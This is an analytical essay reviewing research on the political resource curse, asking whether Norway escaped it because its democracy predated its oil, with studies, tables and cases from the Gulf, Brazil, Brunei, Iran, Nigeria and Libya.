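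Caselli and Tesei tested the effect of price swings, not the first arrival of oil. They count Norway as an oil exporter for the whole period, so the price rise of 1973–74 counts as a Norwegian windfall, although Norway produced hardly any oil then. They also measured "earlier" institutions only four years back, so a country that became democratic decades after its oil boom counts as a democracy, like Norway. The result shows that being democratic protects a country when prices rise, whether democracy or oil came first.

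Caselli and Tesei also do not find that windfalls make a state like Saudi Arabia more autocratic. A country at −10 cannot score any lower, but this limit does not seem to explain their result, because countries at −7 or −6, which had room to fall, also reacted less than those between −5 and 0. Oil may still have helped the Saudi royal family stay in power, but a study of year-to-year changes would miss an effect that kept the score constant.

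Caselli and Tesei's reassuring result for democracies also cannot be assumed to hold for windfalls far bigger than those they studied. Prices in their data grew by about 8% a year on average, though the fastest three-year rise averaged 104% a year. They warn in their conclusion that a large enough windfall could still end a democracy, as it does in their model.

### When a country finds oil

*More Oil, Less Democracy* (Tsui, 2011) came closer to the event that the order argument describes by dating each country's oil wealth from the year its discoveries peaked. Discoveries peaked before 1950 in many Middle Eastern countries and in 1979 in Norway. Governments can influence how much oil they pump but not how much lies underground, so discoveries depend less on politics than production does.

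Tsui found that discovering 100 billion barrels of oil, roughly what Iraq started with, left a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below trend three decades later, or about four points on the Polity scale. The effect came from countries that were not democratic, with essentially no effect in democracies.

In a summary for general readers, Tsui estimates the effect in non-democracies at about 15 points, which was the gap between Bahrain and Saudi Arabia. Adjusting for the quality of the oil and the cost of extracting it raises the estimate to almost 30 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

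Autocracies with oil were "below trend" in the sense that they fell behind countries without oil, which were becoming more democratic. They did not necessarily become less democratic than they had been. Oil seems to have stopped closed systems from opening, which fits the "windfall first" half of the order argument if these countries would otherwise have followed the trend. For the Gulf monarchies, the evidence for that assumption comes from what happened in other places, plus a few short-lived councils like Kuwait's in 1938.

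A discovery of 100 billion barrels is also enormous. If the effect is proportional to size, a discovery of 10 billion barrels would lower a country's level of democracy by about 2 percentage points, too little to notice in one country's history. The estimates become less precise when Tsui measures oil per head, possibly because politicians care about the total. This fits slightly poorly with theories in which rulers buy their citizens' consent, since those theories imply that oil per head should matter most. It also makes the results harder to apply to Kuwait and Qatar, which have a lot of oil and very few citizens.

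Tsui found that oil does more harm to democracy where it is cheap to extract. North Sea oil is expensive to extract because companies have to drill far offshore. Norway therefore had two advantages when it found oil, an old democracy and high costs, while the Gulf had neither. A simple comparison between them attributes the combined effect of both advantages to Norway having democracy first.

### Twelve countries and their doubles

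Averages can hide differences between countries, so *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) examines countries one at a time. It uses synthetic control, which compares each country with a weighted combination of others that did not have the same oil shock. The method chooses the combination that best matches the country's democracy, income, schooling, trade and other characteristics in the years before its discoveries peaked. Colombia's combination, for example, is 88% Spain, 6% Zambia and 5% Tanzania, with a trace of Nepal. Any later gap in democracy between Colombia and this combination is the estimated effect of the oil.

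A gap can also arise by chance, so Masi and Ricciuti ran the same calculation for countries that had no windfall. They counted an effect as real only if it was clearly larger than most of the gaps in those countries.

The table gives their scores, with the earlier ones converted to the usual Polity scale. The last two columns are averages for years 16 to 20 after the peak (years 11 to 15 for Kazakhstan).

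| Country | Peak of discoveries | Average score in the decade before | Score afterwards | Double's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1974 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Colombia | 1992 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| Kazakhstan | 2000 | −3.6 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| Mexico | 1977 | −6.0 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Sudan | 1980 | −6.5 | −7.0 | 4.1 |
| Viet Nam | 1975 | −7.4 | −7.0 | 5.1 |
| Cameroon | 1977 | −7.5 | −4.0 | 4.6 |
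| Republic of Congo | 1984 | −7.5 | −4.6 | 0.5 |
| Brazil | 1975 | −8.5 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Chad | 1977 | −8.6 | −3.2 | 1.4 |
| Tunisia | 1971 | −8.9 | −5.0 | −3.3 |
| Gabon | 1985 | −9.0 | −4.0 | −7.9 |

Only India and Colombia began with high scores. Both ended up below their doubles, but the gaps could easily be due to chance, so Masi and Ricciuti conclude that oil did not affect them. They find lasting damage in six of the other ten countries: Cameroon, Chad, the Republic of Congo, Sudan, Viet Nam and Kazakhstan. Brazil caught up with its double within about ten years. Mexico and Tunisia show no clear pattern, and Gabon did better than its double, probably because of protests that forced political reforms in 1990.

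Two democracies are very weak evidence for a rule. India and Colombia both escaped lasting damage, but that could have been luck, since six of the 12 countries did. Two countries picked at random from the list would have about a 23% chance (6/12 × 5/11) of both being among those six.

Some of the doubles are also hard to believe. India's is 52% Japan and 43% Costa Rica, and is more than five times as rich per head as India was. Brazil's is 83% Portugal, which overthrew its dictatorship in 1974, the year before Brazil's peak. When Masi and Ricciuti leave Portugal out, oil appears to have helped Brazil. Viet Nam's double is mostly Bulgaria and Mali, where one-party rule ended around 1990, but Viet Nam's Communist Party may have survived for reasons other than oil.

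Malaysia would have been a third fairly democratic country in the results, with an average score of about +7 before its discoveries peaked in 1973. Masi and Ricciuti dropped it, along with Pakistan and Thailand, because no mixture of other countries matched it well enough. The sample includes neither Norway nor any Gulf monarchy. It covers only developing countries with enough data whose discoveries peaked in 1970 or later.

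The choice of date is also a problem. Masi and Ricciuti measure from the peak in discoveries, and they suspect that leaders tighten their control of what remains once discoveries decline. That may be true, but the argument about order concerns the arrival of the money. When Masi and Ricciuti reran the calculation from the first giant discovery, for the six countries where they could, India still showed no significant harm.

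### Corruption and hidden money

A country can keep a high Polity score while its officials steal more. Bhattacharyya and Hodler (2010), in *Natural resources, democracy and corruption*, studied corruption itself in 124 countries from 1980 to 2004. They expected bad politicians to behave well only where popular support greatly helps them stay in office. Elsewhere, such politicians have little to lose by stealing, and resource rents give them more to steal.

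They found that higher resource rents went with more corruption in countries with a Polity score of 8.5 or less. That threshold is well above +6, the Polity Project's minimum for a democracy. In 2004, Botswana was above the threshold with a score of 9, while Mexico and Bolivia were below it with 8. Mehlum and colleagues had found a similarly high threshold for economic growth. An ordinary democracy may therefore keep holding elections through a windfall but still become more corrupt.

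In an article summarising their research, Bhattacharyya and Hodler write that countries which find resources after building working democratic institutions handle corruption much better, and they name Australia, Canada and Norway as examples. But they compare each country's resource rents with its institutions in the same period, so their analysis does not test which came first.

*Natural Resources, Democracy and Corruption*, an earlier version covering 99 countries, took more account of history. In that sample, resources were associated with corruption only in countries that had spent more than 60% of the years since 1956 (the starting year given by Masi and Ricciuti) under non-democratic rule. This measures how much democratic experience a country has had, but it does not separate democratic years before the resources from those after.

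Both versions have to rely on ratings of corruption, and raters may expect to find it in oil-rich autocracies. In *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth*, Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues (2017) looked for evidence in bank deposits instead. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, keeps confidential records of foreign bank deposits by the owner's country. They used these records to calculate how much each country's residents held in 17 havens, such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, in every quarter from 1977 to 2010. They then checked how these deposits changed when the oil price moved.

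When the oil price doubled, deposits in tax havens from oil-rich autocracies rose by 22%, or almost 1.5% of those countries' GDP. The doubling raised their GDP by about 10%, which suggests that around 15% of the windfall went into these accounts. Oil-rich countries that were not autocracies showed no such effect.

"Autocracy" here means a Polity score of −5 or lower, so the unaffected group includes many half-free countries as well as Norway. Even fairly weak checks therefore seem to prevent this kind of diversion. This is hard to reconcile with Bhattacharyya and Hodler's threshold of 8.5 unless the two studies measured different behaviour, which they may well have. The flow of oil money into havens was unrelated to corruption ratings from the company whose index Bhattacharyya and Hodler used, and Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues suggest that such ratings miss theft at the very top.

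The bank records do not identify individual owners, so the deposits could belong to firms, ordinary savers or the government itself. Deposits from autocracies grew in the quarters before elections, when those in power had most to fear, and they grew more in countries with a lot of petroleum. This is some evidence that the money belonged to rulers and their associates. The estimate could also be too low, because the records assign an account held through a Panamanian company to Panama, and because bank deposits make up only about a quarter of the wealth in havens.

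Oil income that a Gulf ruler moves abroad may not always count as stolen. Where nobody has separated the ruler's money from the state's, as in Kuwait in the 1930s, the ruler can do this without breaking any rule.

### More money for Brazilian towns

The most direct evidence that windfalls can harm politics inside a democracy comes from Brazil, and it has nothing to do with oil. Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2013), in *The Political Resource Curse*, studied payments from the federal government to towns. The payments depend on population, in steps. A town of 10,189 people is due a third more than a town of 10,188 in the same state. Nothing else of importance should change at that number, so comparing towns just above and just below a step is close to an experiment. (Some towns received the wrong amount, so the researchers used only the part of each payment that the formula explains.)

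Brazil's central government was also auditing randomly chosen towns, which gave the researchers a measure of corruption that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the mayor. In the June 2012 version of the paper, Brollo and colleagues estimate what happened when a town received 10% more:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Towns with any corruption, broadly defined | +4.7 percentage points |
| Towns with serious corruption | +7.3 percentage points |
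| Challengers for mayor with a college degree | −2.7 percentage points |
| Mayor's chance of re-election | +4 percentage points |

Their explanation is that voters see schools and roads but not theft. A mayor with a bigger budget can steal more and still deliver what voters expect. Office then attracts more people who want to steal, particularly those with poor prospects elsewhere, and these weaker challengers make it safer for the mayor to steal more. Elections continue, but they restrain the mayor less. Consistent with this explanation, voters punished exposed corruption less in towns just above a population threshold, where the payments were larger.

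In *The Political Resource Curse Redux*, Jiang (2024) repeated the analysis with a smaller sample and again found that windfalls increased corruption. The effects on challengers' education and on re-election were small and mostly insignificant, though a smaller sample makes them harder to detect. Jiang also followed the same towns over time and found the opposite effect on corruption: towns paid more than the formula allowed had less of it. This comparison is much weaker, because officials may have overpaid some towns for reasons such as a good record. The evidence that windfalls increase corruption therefore looks fairly solid, while the evidence that they lower the quality of candidates looks less so.

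The study shows clearly that more outside money made elected politicians behave worse in a country that kept holding free elections. However, it covered Brazilian mayors rather than national leaders, and their towns did not have to decide what to do with an oilfield. The towns also had a check from above that a national government lacks, because the auditors who uncovered the corruption worked for the central government. Norway's nearest equivalent is the auditor general.

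Something similar may have happened to a whole country, São Tomé and Príncipe, a small island state off West Africa. It had held competitive elections for several years when it announced an oil discovery in 1997–99. Masi and Ricciuti describe research by the economist Pedro Vicente, who compared São Tomé with Cape Verde, another island state with a similar history but no oil. Perceived corruption in São Tomé rose by almost 10% after the announcement and later fell slightly. If Vicente is right, the expectation of oil money alone did some damage, which slightly strengthens the case for writing the rules before a discovery, as Norway did in 1963.

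### When production falls

If oil money helps autocrats stay in power, they should have more trouble doing so when it declines. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) tested this for the Center for Global Development in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*. They followed 36 countries whose oil and gas production per head had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. These include Norway and all the Gulf monarchies except Kuwait. They measured democracy with a 0-to-1 index from the Varieties of Democracy project.

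Before the peak, these countries followed the general trend among oil producers. Fifteen years after it, they were about 9 percentage points above the trend. The gain was about 13 points for countries that peaked after 1980, and about 20 for the six largest producers per head in that group. Ten years after their peaks, 33 of the 36 countries had improved relative to the trend. Government revenue fell, pro-democracy protests became more common, and elections became more competitive.

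This suggests that the damage from an early windfall may be partly reversible. A country that got its oil before its parliament can still become more democratic when the oil money shrinks. But the gains are modest, and even after the peak these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil. Those that peaked after 1980 mostly stopped falling further behind the countries without oil.

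The Gulf cases fit the explanation badly. Saudi production per head peaked in 1974, just as the jump in prices was making the kingdom far richer, and Qatar's peaked a year earlier. Neither government was short of money in the years that followed. Andersen, Hamang and Ross find that their result holds when they exclude these countries, along with 11 others where a war, coup or similar event happened around the time of the peak. It also holds without the most and least democratic countries, including Norway, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman. The finding therefore depends little on the countries at the centre of the order argument, and it may not apply to them.

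### Where each study draws the line

How democratic a country must be to avoid harm from a windfall depends heavily on the kind of harm. Modest political competition is associated with less oil money in tax havens, while protection from corruption seems to require a Polity score of 9 or 10. Norway meets every threshold in the table, so none of these studies can show which of its institutions mattered or whether they had to predate the oil.

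| Study | Windfall | Dividing line | More democratic side | Less democratic side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caselli and Tesei | Higher price of the main export | Polity score of 0, four years earlier | No effect on the score | Score falls, most in weak autocracies |
| Tsui | Oil discoveries | Democratic or not | Essentially no effect | Almost 20 points below trend per 100 billion barrels |
| Masi and Ricciuti | Peak of oil discoveries | India and Colombia (above +8) against the rest | No clear effect | Lasting harm in 6 of 10 countries |
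| Bhattacharyya and Hodler | Resource rents | Polity score of 8.5 | No rise in corruption | More corruption |
| Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues | Higher oil price | Polity score of −5 | No effect on haven deposits | About 15% of the windfall goes to havens |
| Brollo and colleagues | Federal payments to towns | None, as every town is in Brazil | More corruption | Not studied |
| Andersen, Hamang and Ross | Falling oil production | None | About 9 points more democratic across all 36 countries | Included in the same average |

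## Is it the order, or other differences between Norway and the Gulf?

Without oil, Norway would almost certainly still be a democracy today, and the Gulf monarchies probably still would not be. Much of the contrast between them therefore has nothing to do with oil, and whether democracy or oil came first can explain only the rest. Some of their neighbours are fairly close approximations of Norway or Kuwait without oil.

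### Norway without oil

Denmark and Sweden resemble Norway in language, religion, law and economic institutions, and their parliaments won control of the government not long after Norway's did. Denmark's king first accepted a cabinet backed by the elected lower house in 1901, and Sweden's king permanently accepted parliamentary control in 1917. All three countries have had a Polity score of +10 since the late 1940s. As far as that score can measure, oil did not build or damage Norway's democracy.

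The windfall was big enough to change other things. Røed Larsen (2003), in *Are Rich Countries Immune to the Resource Curse?*, compared income per head in Norway, Denmark and Sweden from 1960 to 2002. In 1960 Norway was the poorest of the three, though still eighth in the world. To find out when the gap with Denmark began to close faster, Røed Larsen split the series at each year from 1965 to 1982 and checked how much better two separate trends fitted than one. The best split was 1975, a few years after oil production began, and chance alone would produce a break that clear less than 1% of the time. The break in the gap with Sweden came slightly earlier. Norway caught up with both countries in the 1980s and was second in the world by 2002.

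Røed Larsen also saw possible signs of a late, mild curse. Norway's lead over Sweden peaked at $6,431 per person in 1997 and had shrunk to $4,837 by 2002, perhaps because voters wanted to spend the growing oil fund at home. That period is too short to settle the question, and rising oil prices soon put Norway far ahead again.

Denmark is an imperfect comparison because it has oil too, producing about a tenth as much as Norway in 2003. Sweden has practically none. A bigger limitation is that by the 1970s all three countries had not only strong parliaments but also educated people, honest officials and a strong belief in equality. Røed Larsen credits all of these for Norway's success. No Scandinavian country got oil before it had a parliament, so comparing Norway with its neighbours shows that its democracy was safe but can't identify the reason.

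### The Gulf without oil

Jordan is an Arab monarchy with very little oil. Its opposition won the 1956 election and formed a government. King Hussein dismissed that government the following April and then banned political parties. Jordanians elected no new parliament between 1967 and 1989. They have elected one regularly since then, but the king still picks the prime minister and the upper house. Kuwait had roughly the same arrangement while its assembly was sitting.

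Jordan has little oil, but it too has relied on rents, in the form of foreign aid. Britain paid for Jordan's army until 1957, and the United States and the Gulf states have since given the country a lot of aid, some of it from oil revenue.

Yemen is a useful comparison only up to the 1980s, when it found oil. In the north, army officers overthrew the ruling imam in 1962. The south is a closer match for the Gulf because its sheikhs and sultans had signed similar protection treaties with Britain, but they had no oil. When Britain left in 1967, a revolutionary movement overthrew them and set up a Marxist state that allowed no opposition. Oil may well have saved the Gulf's ruling families from a similar fate, but the fall of Yemen's rulers did not lead to democracy.

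Saudi Arabia's Polity score of −10 is 20 points below Norway's. Jordan's score in the 2010s was about −3, which is 13 points below Sweden's. If Jordan and Sweden show what would have happened without oil, oil accounts for roughly 7 of the 20 points between Saudi Arabia and Norway. Kuwait scored −7 before the suspension of 2024, 17 points below Norway, so the same calculation attributes only 4 points to oil. One neighbour on each side is very little evidence for these estimates, and the aid Jordan receives may have kept its score low.

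The calculation fits a conditional effect but not the strong form of the order argument. Under a conditional effect, the windfall did no harm in Norway and some in the Gulf. The strong form fails to fit because Jordan had plenty of time to build lasting checks before any windfall, but its kings kept it from doing so.

### Does oil harm democracy at all?

Some researchers doubt that even a conditional effect exists. The best-known challenge is *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo. Because countries with oil differ from countries without it in many ways, Haber and Menaldo compared each country with itself over time, using data that go back as far as 1800. They plotted resource income against Polity scores for 53 resource-reliant countries. Democracy seemed to suffer in 8 and benefit in 19, with no clear pattern in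 the other 26. Their statistical tests, which covered up to 163 countries, also found no general resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The big oil change* and came to a different conclusion. They first object that the 53 countries have no control group. Suppose, with invented figures, that an oil state's democracy score rises from −8 to −4 while similar countries without oil rise from −8 to +4. The oil state has improved, but it is 8 points below where it might have been without oil. This is roughly what happened after the late 1970s, when democracy spread quickly in much of the world and more slowly in oil states.

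Their second objection is that countries produced hardly any oil for most of those two centuries. No country produced as much as $100 worth per head (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies kept most of the rents until the governments of oil-producing countries renegotiated their contracts or nationalised the industry, mostly in the 1970s. Andersen and Ross cite one estimate that these governments' share of profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974.

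The table gives the chance that a country would become democratic in any one year.

| Period and definition of an oil producer | Without oil | With oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980, over $100 a head | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002, over $100 a head | 3.70% | 1.56% |
| 1981–2002, over $500 a head | 3.51% | 0.74% |

An autocracy with a steady 3.70% chance of becoming democratic each year has a 56% chance of doing so within 22 years. If the yearly chance is 1.56%, the 22-year chance is 29%, and if it is 0.74%, the 22-year chance is 15%.

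The regressions show a less dramatic effect. When Andersen and Ross allowed oil's effect to change after 1984, an extra $2,618 of oil income per head lowered a country's democracy score by 4.7 points out of 100 over five years, or about one point on the usual Polity scale. With the change set at 1980, the score fell by only one point out of 100. They consider both estimates too low because the model averages autocracies with democracies, and oil does not seem to harm democracies.

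Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent (2016) were not persuaded. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, they reran the analysis using only the years after 1980, when the harm should have been clearest, and the estimated effect of oil turned positive. Their own study of up to 61 oil producers from 1974 to 2008 found no reliable long-run effect of oil on the Polity score, civil liberties or political rights.

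This is a fair criticism of the regressions, but it weakens the table less. As with Caselli and Tesei's study, a model of changes within each country can miss oil's effect when oil keeps an autocracy in place. Blanco and colleagues also had to leave Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE out of their Polity tests because the scores never changed. They included Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman, and found no clear harm to democracy in the Middle East as a group.

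They also cite a 2014 review by Anar Ahmadov, which pooled 29 studies and found that oil had a small negative effect on democracy on average. The effect was somewhat more negative in the Middle East and North Africa, and positive in Latin America.

### The 1970s as a common starting point

If Andersen and Ross are right about the 1970s, Norway and the Gulf monarchies are more comparable than their discovery dates suggest. Oil prices quadrupled for both in 1973–74, and their governments took most of the rents. Norway set up a state oil company just as the Gulf states were taking over foreign ones. Neither the period nor state control of oil can therefore explain why their politics differed. Their institutions could explain it, because parliament already controlled the budget in Norway, as ruling families did in the Gulf.

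The same dating is a problem for the order argument, though. If the windfall that matters is the 1970s one, Kuwait and Bahrain both had elected assemblies when it arrived, and their emirs had shut both down by the end of 1976, while the money was still coming in.

Defenders of the order argument can reply that these assemblies were too young and weak to count as checks, and that both rulers had already received decades of oil income. That is probably correct. But defenders then need a way to judge a parliament's strength without relying on whether it survived. Otherwise they could dismiss every parliament that fell as too weak, and no case could count against the argument.

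### States that oil helped to create

Several Gulf monarchies might not exist as separate countries without oil and British protection. Smith and Waldner argue that this distorts the statistics, because researchers can only study the countries that survived.

Suppose there are ten small sheikhdoms, each an autocracy under a single ruling family. Five have oil, and a foreign power protects them until they become independent. Larger neighbours annex the other five. Oil affects which sheikhdoms survive, but it doesn't make any of them autocratic. A researcher who later lists the world's countries will find the five with oil and no small sheikhdom without it. Comparing those five with the rest of the world will make oil look like a cause of autocracy.

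Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, call this a form of collider bias, a false link that appears when both variables being studied affect which cases enter the data. When they correct for it, they find no evidence of a political resource curse. They suspect that oil has helped some new democracies elsewhere to last.

The cases behind the statistics make this a serious worry. Andersen and Ross list eleven countries that already produced over $500 worth of oil per head in 1970, including all six Gulf monarchies.

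The argument applies to the small states on the Gulf's western shore (Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar and the emirates that became the UAE), but not to Saudi Arabia or Oman. Saudi Arabia's first king had conquered its territory before oil was discovered there, and Oman existed long before its oil was found. For Kuwait, British protection probably mattered more than oil at first, since Britain helped it survive attacks by Saudi tribal forces in 1920, long before oil was discovered there.

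### Brunei

The process also occurred outside the Gulf, in Brunei, a sultanate of fewer than 500,000 people on the island of Borneo. In the late nineteenth century Brunei's neighbours were steadily taking its land, and Britain, which had made it a protectorate in 1888, did little to stop them. Prospectors found oil in 1903. According to Phenomenal World's *Oil in the Imperial Periphery* (2025), Britain signed a treaty three years later that ended the loss of territory and secured the succession of the sultan's family.

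In 1961 Malaya's prime minister invited Brunei to join a new federation, Malaysia. Britain supported the plan, and the sultan initially did too. In the talks, Malaya wanted Brunei to contribute $70 million a year to the federal budget, and Brunei offered $30 million. They settled on $40 million but could not agree on who would control any new oilfields, and Malaysia was formed in September 1963 without Brunei.

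Brunei also had a large opposition party, which won local elections by a landslide in 1962. The sultan refused to work with it, and that December the party rebelled and seized most of the country. British troops put the revolt down within two weeks. Their intervention convinced the sultan that Britain would protect him whether or not he joined Malaysia, and no party has been able to challenge a sultan since.

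*Colonial origins of the resource curse* concludes that oil and indirect British rule together produced both the state of Brunei and its autocracy. Oil therefore did real political harm there, even though Brunei is a clear example of survivorship bias. The neighbouring territories of Sarawak and North Borneo joined Malaysia, whose citizens voted out the ruling coalition in 2018. Bruneians would probably have more say over their government if their country had been too poor to refuse to join Malaysia too.

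According to Phenomenal World, Qatar and Bahrain also declined to join the UAE. Their people lost less by it, because the UAE's rulers do not answer to voters either. Qatar would have been no freer as part of Saudi Arabia. So in the small Gulf states, oil may have determined which family rules and where the border runs without depriving anyone of a democracy.

Timing also matters in this account. *Theory of Separate Independence*, a chapter on how such colonies avoided mergers, points out that oil production had to start after colonial rule began and well before the end of the decades in which new states could easily form. Unlike the order argument, this explanation depends on whether oil came before independence and does not involve a parliament.

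### Using geology to separate oil from politics

If the resource curse were due only to a few Gulf states that remained independent because of oil, it should disappear when those states are left out. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* (Cassidy, 2015) provides a test of this.

Oil production depends partly on politics, because companies prefer to drill in well-governed countries, but geology does not. Oil forms in sedimentary basins, where layers of mud and sand buried the remains of tiny sea creatures millions of years ago. The basins that best predict oil production lie where two continents have collided, as in the Persian Gulf. Cassidy used the area of these basins to predict how much oil each country would produce per head between 1966 and 2008, allowing for its region, size, coastline, mountains and soil. Cassidy then checked whether countries with more predicted oil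 were less democratic.

They were. The standard comparison in the study is between two countries of which one produces about 70 times as much oil per head as the other. The country with more oil scored about 3 Polity points lower in 2008. It also collected only about half as much tax, apart from oil revenue, as a share of its economy, which fits the tax theory. It was richer, too. Before 1940, when oil was worth little, countries with these basins were no less democratic than others, so the rocks do not simply mark out places that were always autocratic. (The small Gulf states were not yet independent and have no scores for those years.)

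Cassidy then dropped 61 of the 157 countries because their land borders might have been drawn with oil in mind. Those 61 should include most of the small Gulf states, yet the results hardly changed. Both this finding and the lasting damage that Masi and Ricciuti found in six countries outside Arabia are hard to reconcile with Smith and Waldner's view that the curse is overwhelmingly confined to that region.

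However, the basins are most common in countries with large Muslim populations. When Cassidy controlled for the Muslim share of the population in 1950, the estimated harm to democracy shrank and was no longer statistically significant, though the fall in taxation remained. Oil and the shared history of the Middle East overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate in the data.

The study also comes closer than most to testing order, because it divides countries by how tightly institutions limited their rulers in 1950–65, before the windfall of the 1970s. Using the same 70-fold difference in production:

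| Limits on the ruler, 1950–65 | Effect of more oil on the 2008 Polity score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | About −3.7 points | Yes |
| Stronger | About −2.3 points | No |

The order argument predicts this pattern, but the difference between the two rows could easily be due to chance, as Cassidy acknowledges. The second figure also still shows considerable harm. Countries that became independent after 1965 have no score for the earlier period, so the test excludes Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE.

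### What else was different

Norway and the Gulf monarchies differed in nearly every way when the oil money arrived. The last column gives a judgment on whether each difference could have produced the political contrast by itself, regardless of whether oil or parliament came first.

| Difference | Norway | Gulf monarchies | Enough without order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income before oil | Eighth in the world in 1960 | Poor, especially after the pearl trade collapsed | Possibly |
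| Schooling | Nearly everyone could read | Three schools in all of Oman in 1970 | Possibly |
| Size of the windfall | A quarter to a third of state revenue in recent years | 90% or more of state revenue in the 1980s | Possibly |
| Cost of extraction | High, because the oil is offshore | Among the lowest in the world | In part |
| Population around 1970 | 3.9 million | From about 100,000 in Qatar to about 6 million in Saudi Arabia | No |
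| Outside protection | Membership of NATO | British and later American backing for ruling families | For the Gulf's side of it |

Population is the easiest to dismiss, since Saudi Arabia had more people than Norway and is no more democratic than Qatar.

The effects of income and schooling are harder to judge. Blanco and colleagues note that Middle Eastern countries had very low levels of education, urbanisation and state capacity when they found oil, and think this helps explain why they had so little democracy. Norway had the advantages they lacked. But Gulf citizens are now well educated and, in the smaller states, very rich, and they still have no meaningful vote. Either these advantages help democracy only when they come before oil, which is itself a kind of argument about order, or they matter less than they seem to.

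The size and cost of the windfall may be the most neglected difference. The tax theory and Caselli and Tesei's model both imply that a big enough windfall could overwhelm an old parliament. Norway's windfall was never that big, so the survival of its democracy is weak evidence about what would happen to one that drew 90% of its revenue from rents.

Outside protection could explain much of why checks on rulers didn't develop in the Gulf. Rulers there resisted demands for councils with British help before most of them had much oil, and Brunei's sultan also survived a revolt with British help. In southern Arabia, where there was no oil, the sheikhs lost power as soon as British protection ended. The Gulf rulers stayed in power after they lost that protection in 1971, but by then they had oil money and, increasingly, American support. Protection alone may have been enough to stop checks from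 developing, and oil may then have helped the ruling families stay in power without Britain's protection.

Some of these differences may be part of how the order mattered. Johan Sverdrup's government passed the school laws of 1889 that gave every child seven years of schooling, and the Storting built up the tax system that later kept oil from dominating the budget. If early checks protected Norway partly by making it educated and well taxed, a study that holds schooling and taxes constant will understate what the checks did. But Denmark and Sweden became educated and well taxed under kings who still chose their own ministers, so a country could do so without checks as strong as Norway's.

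## Which countries do not fit the rule?

Iran had an elected parliament before it had oil, but later lost that parliament. Mexico and Indonesia became democracies after decades as oil producers. Botswana and Trinidad and Tobago kept young parliaments through large windfalls. These cases show that the rule has exceptions, but not how common they are.

Oil exporters outside Arabia do change their political systems, but their democratic gains tend not to last. Rough evidence comes from *Oil countries* (Paldam and Saadaoui, 2025), which tracks the Polity scores of 18 countries from 1950 to 2018, all of them in or close to OPEC and poor when they found oil. In the 12 countries outside Arabia, scores moved by 2.3% of the scale in an average year, about as much as in other non-Western countries. Most of these ups and downs cancelled out, leaving a net gain of 0.14% of the scale a year, too small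 to tell apart from zero, compared with 0.47% in the other non-Western countries. Over 50 years, that comes to 1.4 Polity points for an oil exporter and 4.7 for the other countries.

None of the 18 countries was a settled democracy before oil, so these figures don't cover a case like Norway's. Paldam and Saadaoui list pre-oil Iran simply as a kingdom, which is true but leaves out its parliament.

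### Iran

In 1906 strikes and protests in Tehran forced the shah to grant an elected assembly, the Majlis. The new constitution gave it control of the budget and required its consent for foreign loans, treaties and concessions. But the same shah's government had already granted the most important concession in 1901, when it sold a British investor, William Knox D'Arcy, the right to most of the country's oil for 60 years in return for 16% of the profits.

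D'Arcy's drillers struck oil in Iran on 26 May 1908. Four weeks later a new shah ordered his Cossack Brigade, led by Russian officers, to shell the Majlis (parliament). Nobody had yet earned anything from the oil, so the oil cannot have caused the attack. Supporters of the constitution retook Tehran in 1909, but in 1911 Russia sent troops and an ultimatum, and the government closed the Majlis again. Reza Khan, an officer from the same brigade, seized power in 1921 and became shah in 1925, keeping the Majlis but deciding who sat in it.

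The Majlis regained its independence after Britain and the Soviet Union invaded in 1941 and forced Reza Shah out. In 1951 it voted to nationalise the oil industry. Britain answered with a boycott that stopped nearly all of Iran's oil exports. When Iranian officers overthrew the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, in August 1953 with American and British help, the Iranian state was therefore receiving almost no oil money. (Mosaddegh had also just dissolved the Majlis himself, after a referendum with separate ballot boxes for yes and no.)

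Oil helped destroy Iran's parliament by giving foreign governments a reason to intervene. This mechanism differs from any in the rentier theories, which are about what a ruler does with revenue. The revenue came afterwards, rising from about $34 million in 1954–55 to about $20 billion in 1975–76, and it went to a shah who no longer faced a working parliament. In 1975 he replaced the existing parties with a single one.

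Oil money did not save the Shah of Iran from the revolution of 1979. He had few defenders when crowds came out to protest. Smith and Waldner cite the sociologist Theda Skocpol's explanation that, because he lived on oil revenue, he had not needed an alliance with any independent social class.

### Nigeria and Libya

Nigeria became independent in October 1960 with an elected federal parliament, two years after its first oil exports. Soldiers overthrew the government in January 1966. Conflict between the regions was a likelier cause than oil, which still supplied only a small part of the state's revenue. The regions had disputed a census, a federal election in 1964 and a violent regional election in 1965. Oil made the conflict worse after the Eastern Region seceded as Biafra in 1967. Biafra claimed much of the country's oil, which gave the federal government another reason to fight.

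A military government then received the revenue from Nigeria's oil boom of the 1970s. The military handed power to elected civilians in 1979 and took it back on the last day of 1983, after oil earnings had fallen by more than half. Nigeria has had elected governments since 1999, and in 2015 a sitting president lost an election and conceded for the first time. Its elections are often violent and sometimes fraudulent, but it is hard to argue that oil simply kept the country autocratic. Herb reports a study by Yu-Ming Liou and Paul Musgrave of seven countries that became rentier states after the 1973 price shock. In that study, Algeria developed much as the usual theory predicts, but Nigeria and Ecuador did not.

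Libya looks at first like a better example of oil money destroying a young constitution. It became independent in December 1951 under King Idris, with an elected lower house, and oil exports began in 1961. In September 1969 junior officers led by Muammar Gaddafi deposed the king. By then Libya was exporting around three million barrels a day.

Libya had a parliament before the oil money arrived, but it had little power left because the government had banned political parties after the first election, in 1952. Officers led by Gaddafi then overthrew a rich and unpopular monarch, which counts more against the claim that oil protects autocrats than against the claim that checks protect democracies. Oil probably did help Gaddafi stay in power for the next 42 years.

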